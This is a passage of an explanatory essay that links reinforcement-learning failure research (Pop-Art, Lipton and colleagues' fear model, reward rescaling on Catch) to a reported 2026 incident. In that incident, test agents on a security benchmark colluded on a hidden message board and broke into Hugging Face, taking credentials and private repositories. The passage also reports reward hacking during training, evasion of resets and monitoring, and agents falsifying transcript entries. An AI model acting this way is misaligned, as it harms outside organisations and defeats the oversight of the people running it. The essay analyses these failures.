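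*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended the method to a single agent that learned all 57 games. The agent's median score was 110 per cent of human performance with reward clipping and 101 per cent without. Without Pop-Art, the same agent barely reached 60 per cent with clipping and stayed close to zero without clipping. Later agents mostly switched to squashing large predicted values with a fixed formula, which *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the dominant approach to unclipped Atari rewards.

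These experiments measured game scores and did not count deaths. The only penalty for losing a game was missing the points the agent could still have won.

### Agents that forget their failures

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) counted failures directly in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. They built a game, Adventure Seeker, in which a player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn the player steps 0.01 up or down, with some random noise, and earns a reward equal to the position. A player who goes past either end falls off, and the episode ends.

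The simple solution to the game is to climb until the edge is near and then hover below it. A player who starts at 0.5 and always climbs collects a total reward of about 37 before falling. One who climbs to 0.9 and stays there has about 890 after a thousand turns. Falling therefore carries a large penalty in lost future reward, even though the game subtracts nothing for the fall itself.

A DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but as training continued it went back to climbing regardless of its position and periodically fell off. On Cart-Pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the DQN's failures settled at a constant rate per turn. Total failures therefore grow in proportion to experience, whereas under the theorems the average loss shrinks towards zero.

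This happens because a DQN trains on a replay buffer, a store of recent steps in which new steps replace old ones. A successful agent stops producing examples of falls, so the buffer eventually contains none. Without those examples, the network's estimates near the edge become less accurate until the agent falls again. Lipton and colleagues argue that a large negative reward does not solve the problem, because it discourages the agent only while examples of it remain in the buffer.

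The 2013 Atari agent stored its latest million frames. At one frame per step, that buffer would hold 50,000 of the robot's 20-step episodes. If the robot forgot the stairs each time the buffer turned over, it would fall at least 20 times in a million episodes and 2,000 times in a hundred million, regardless of the penalty the owner set for a fall.

Lipton and colleagues' remedy is a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within a few steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm adds the steps just before it to a permanent store of dangerous states. It trains the fear model on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so the dangerous ones never become too rare to matter. The DQN then learns towards

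$$r + \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda F(s'),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ the next state, $Q$ the network's estimate of future reward and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ gradually from zero.

On Adventure Seeker, with $\lambda = 40$ and a warning distance of five steps, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, a five-step warning came too late to save the pole, and some agents failed many times. With a distance of 20 steps, the agents did far better than the ordinary DQN. Simply training more often on stored catastrophes did not improve on the DQN.

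Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe in three Atari games, with $\lambda = 0.5$. In Asteroids, the fear model increased reward and reduced deaths. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent earned nothing in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with the fear model learned to cross. In Seaquest, the fear model increased reward but left the death rate about the same. They suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that trades lives for points. Higher reward is therefore weak evidence of fewer failures, even for a method designed to prevent them.

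Their main theorem also concerns reward and doesn't limit the number of catastrophes during learning. If step rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters the danger zone with probability at most $\epsilon$, an agent that plans optimally with a perfect fear model loses at most $\lambda\epsilon$ in average reward, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty therefore weakens the guarantee. With $\lambda = 40$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 0.4 out of a possible 1. The fear model has to see catastrophes to learn from them, which is harmless when a simulator restarts the game, and Lipton and colleagues remark that lost Atari lives don't matter but that robots are expensive.

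### Changing the size of the reward

Rescaling every reward by the same factor, which is harmless in the regret theorems, can decide whether a neural network learns at all. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) trained A2C, a standard learning algorithm, on the simple game Catch with all rewards multiplied by 0.001, 1 or 1,000. It compared the plain algorithm with a version that used Pop-Art, in 12 runs each:

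| Rewards multiplied by | Plain A2C | A2C with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

Pop-Art restored learning when rewards were very large but not when they were very small, and both versions then stayed close to random play. This is a problem for an owner who treats a fall as equivalent to losing 1,000 deliveries and then rescales so that the total reward is at most 1. A front-desk delivery is then worth about 0.001, the scale at which both versions failed on Catch. The robot's case differs because it would also receive a bonus of 0.999 for staying upright, but that bonus might make so small a difference even harder to learn.

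The Catch experiment scaled all rewards together, so the penalty for a failure never changed relative to the reward for a success. Lipton and colleagues used penalties of 40 and 0.5, but in different games. Neither study therefore shows how the number of failures changes when a designer raises only the penalty. In the simplified calculation for the optimistic robot, raising the penalty had little effect on the number of failures, because the robot had to try the stairs before it could learn the penalty.

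### The breach of Hugging Face

The simulators in these experiments stop when the game ends. In July 2026, language-model agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who work outside OpenAI, also examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a research organisation.

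OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given security flaw. An agent passes a task by submitting a secret string that it should be able to get only through the flaw. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained the string, so damage to anyone else's systems could not lower the score.

No model had solved 198 of the tasks, and the agents knew that some were impossible. An agent that follows the rules on an impossible task gets a return of 0 whatever else it does. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely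 to take part when they could work on a task for longer.

The messages contain a real case of the penalty-free risk that a capped return creates. Many agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for having seen the answer by a shortcut. Other agents recruited them for experiments that were likely to wreck the recruits' runs, and one recruiter pointed out that the recipient had no score left to lose. Similarly, once the robot has collected its full reward, a fall no longer lowers its return.

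The agents were mistaken about the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, they could have passed by submitting the strings they had already worked out by the shortcut. Under OpenAI's scoring, the best policy on an impossible task was to cheat, and an honest agent had a regret of 1. Neither report identifies any gain in score from the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to copy.

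Other organisations bore much of the harm. The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used a customer's environment at the cloud provider Modal as a base for the attack and stored material in a user's account at another service, which OpenAI does not name. Modal said its own platform was not compromised. At OpenAI, heavy traffic from agents had already knocked out a shared internal service on July 4, and after the breach the company rebuilt a computing cluster and stopped all work with the main model involved.

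### What the reset did not undo

OpenAI gave each run its own isolated environment, much as the technician resets the robot. The shared service was outside those environments, so anything agents left there remained available to others. On July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents running a different model found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to the service. In the proofs with carry-over, this is a change in the start state, and here it helped another model's agents do more damage.

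On July 6 OpenAI replaced the shared service with a fresh copy, which erased the messages on an earlier board but did not change the trained model. Two days later agents were exchanging messages again by a new route. Their model had trained during weeks in which agents could already communicate this way, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea more obvious to them.

OpenAI also traced some of the behaviour to rewards. In one training task, an agent gained access to the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it, and received a positive reward. In other tasks, agents earned reward after working around the limits of their environment, and these workarounds became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Because the reward depended only on the result, training also reinforced the methods agents used to reach it.

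People could intervene only if they noticed the problem in time. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several missed warnings. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

After the incident, OpenAI tested the same kind of agents with the instructions and software that customers use. In preliminary tests, their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This controlled experiment on agents scored pass or fail changed their instructions and tools but did not add a penalty for doing damage.

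The incident does not show how often an agent causes this kind of harm. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 involved are a few per cent at most. But the agents did not act independently. More than 90 per cent of those active on the message board during the attack joined it, and most might not have done so if one agent had not found working credentials. The 700 runs are therefore closer to a single event than to 700 separate errors. In a regret bound, they would count as at most 700 failed tasks, even if the agents had taken 400 repositories instead of four.

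The independent account also has weaknesses. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too much text to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and could not rule out that its analysis misled them. The agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have behaved worse under other circumstances.
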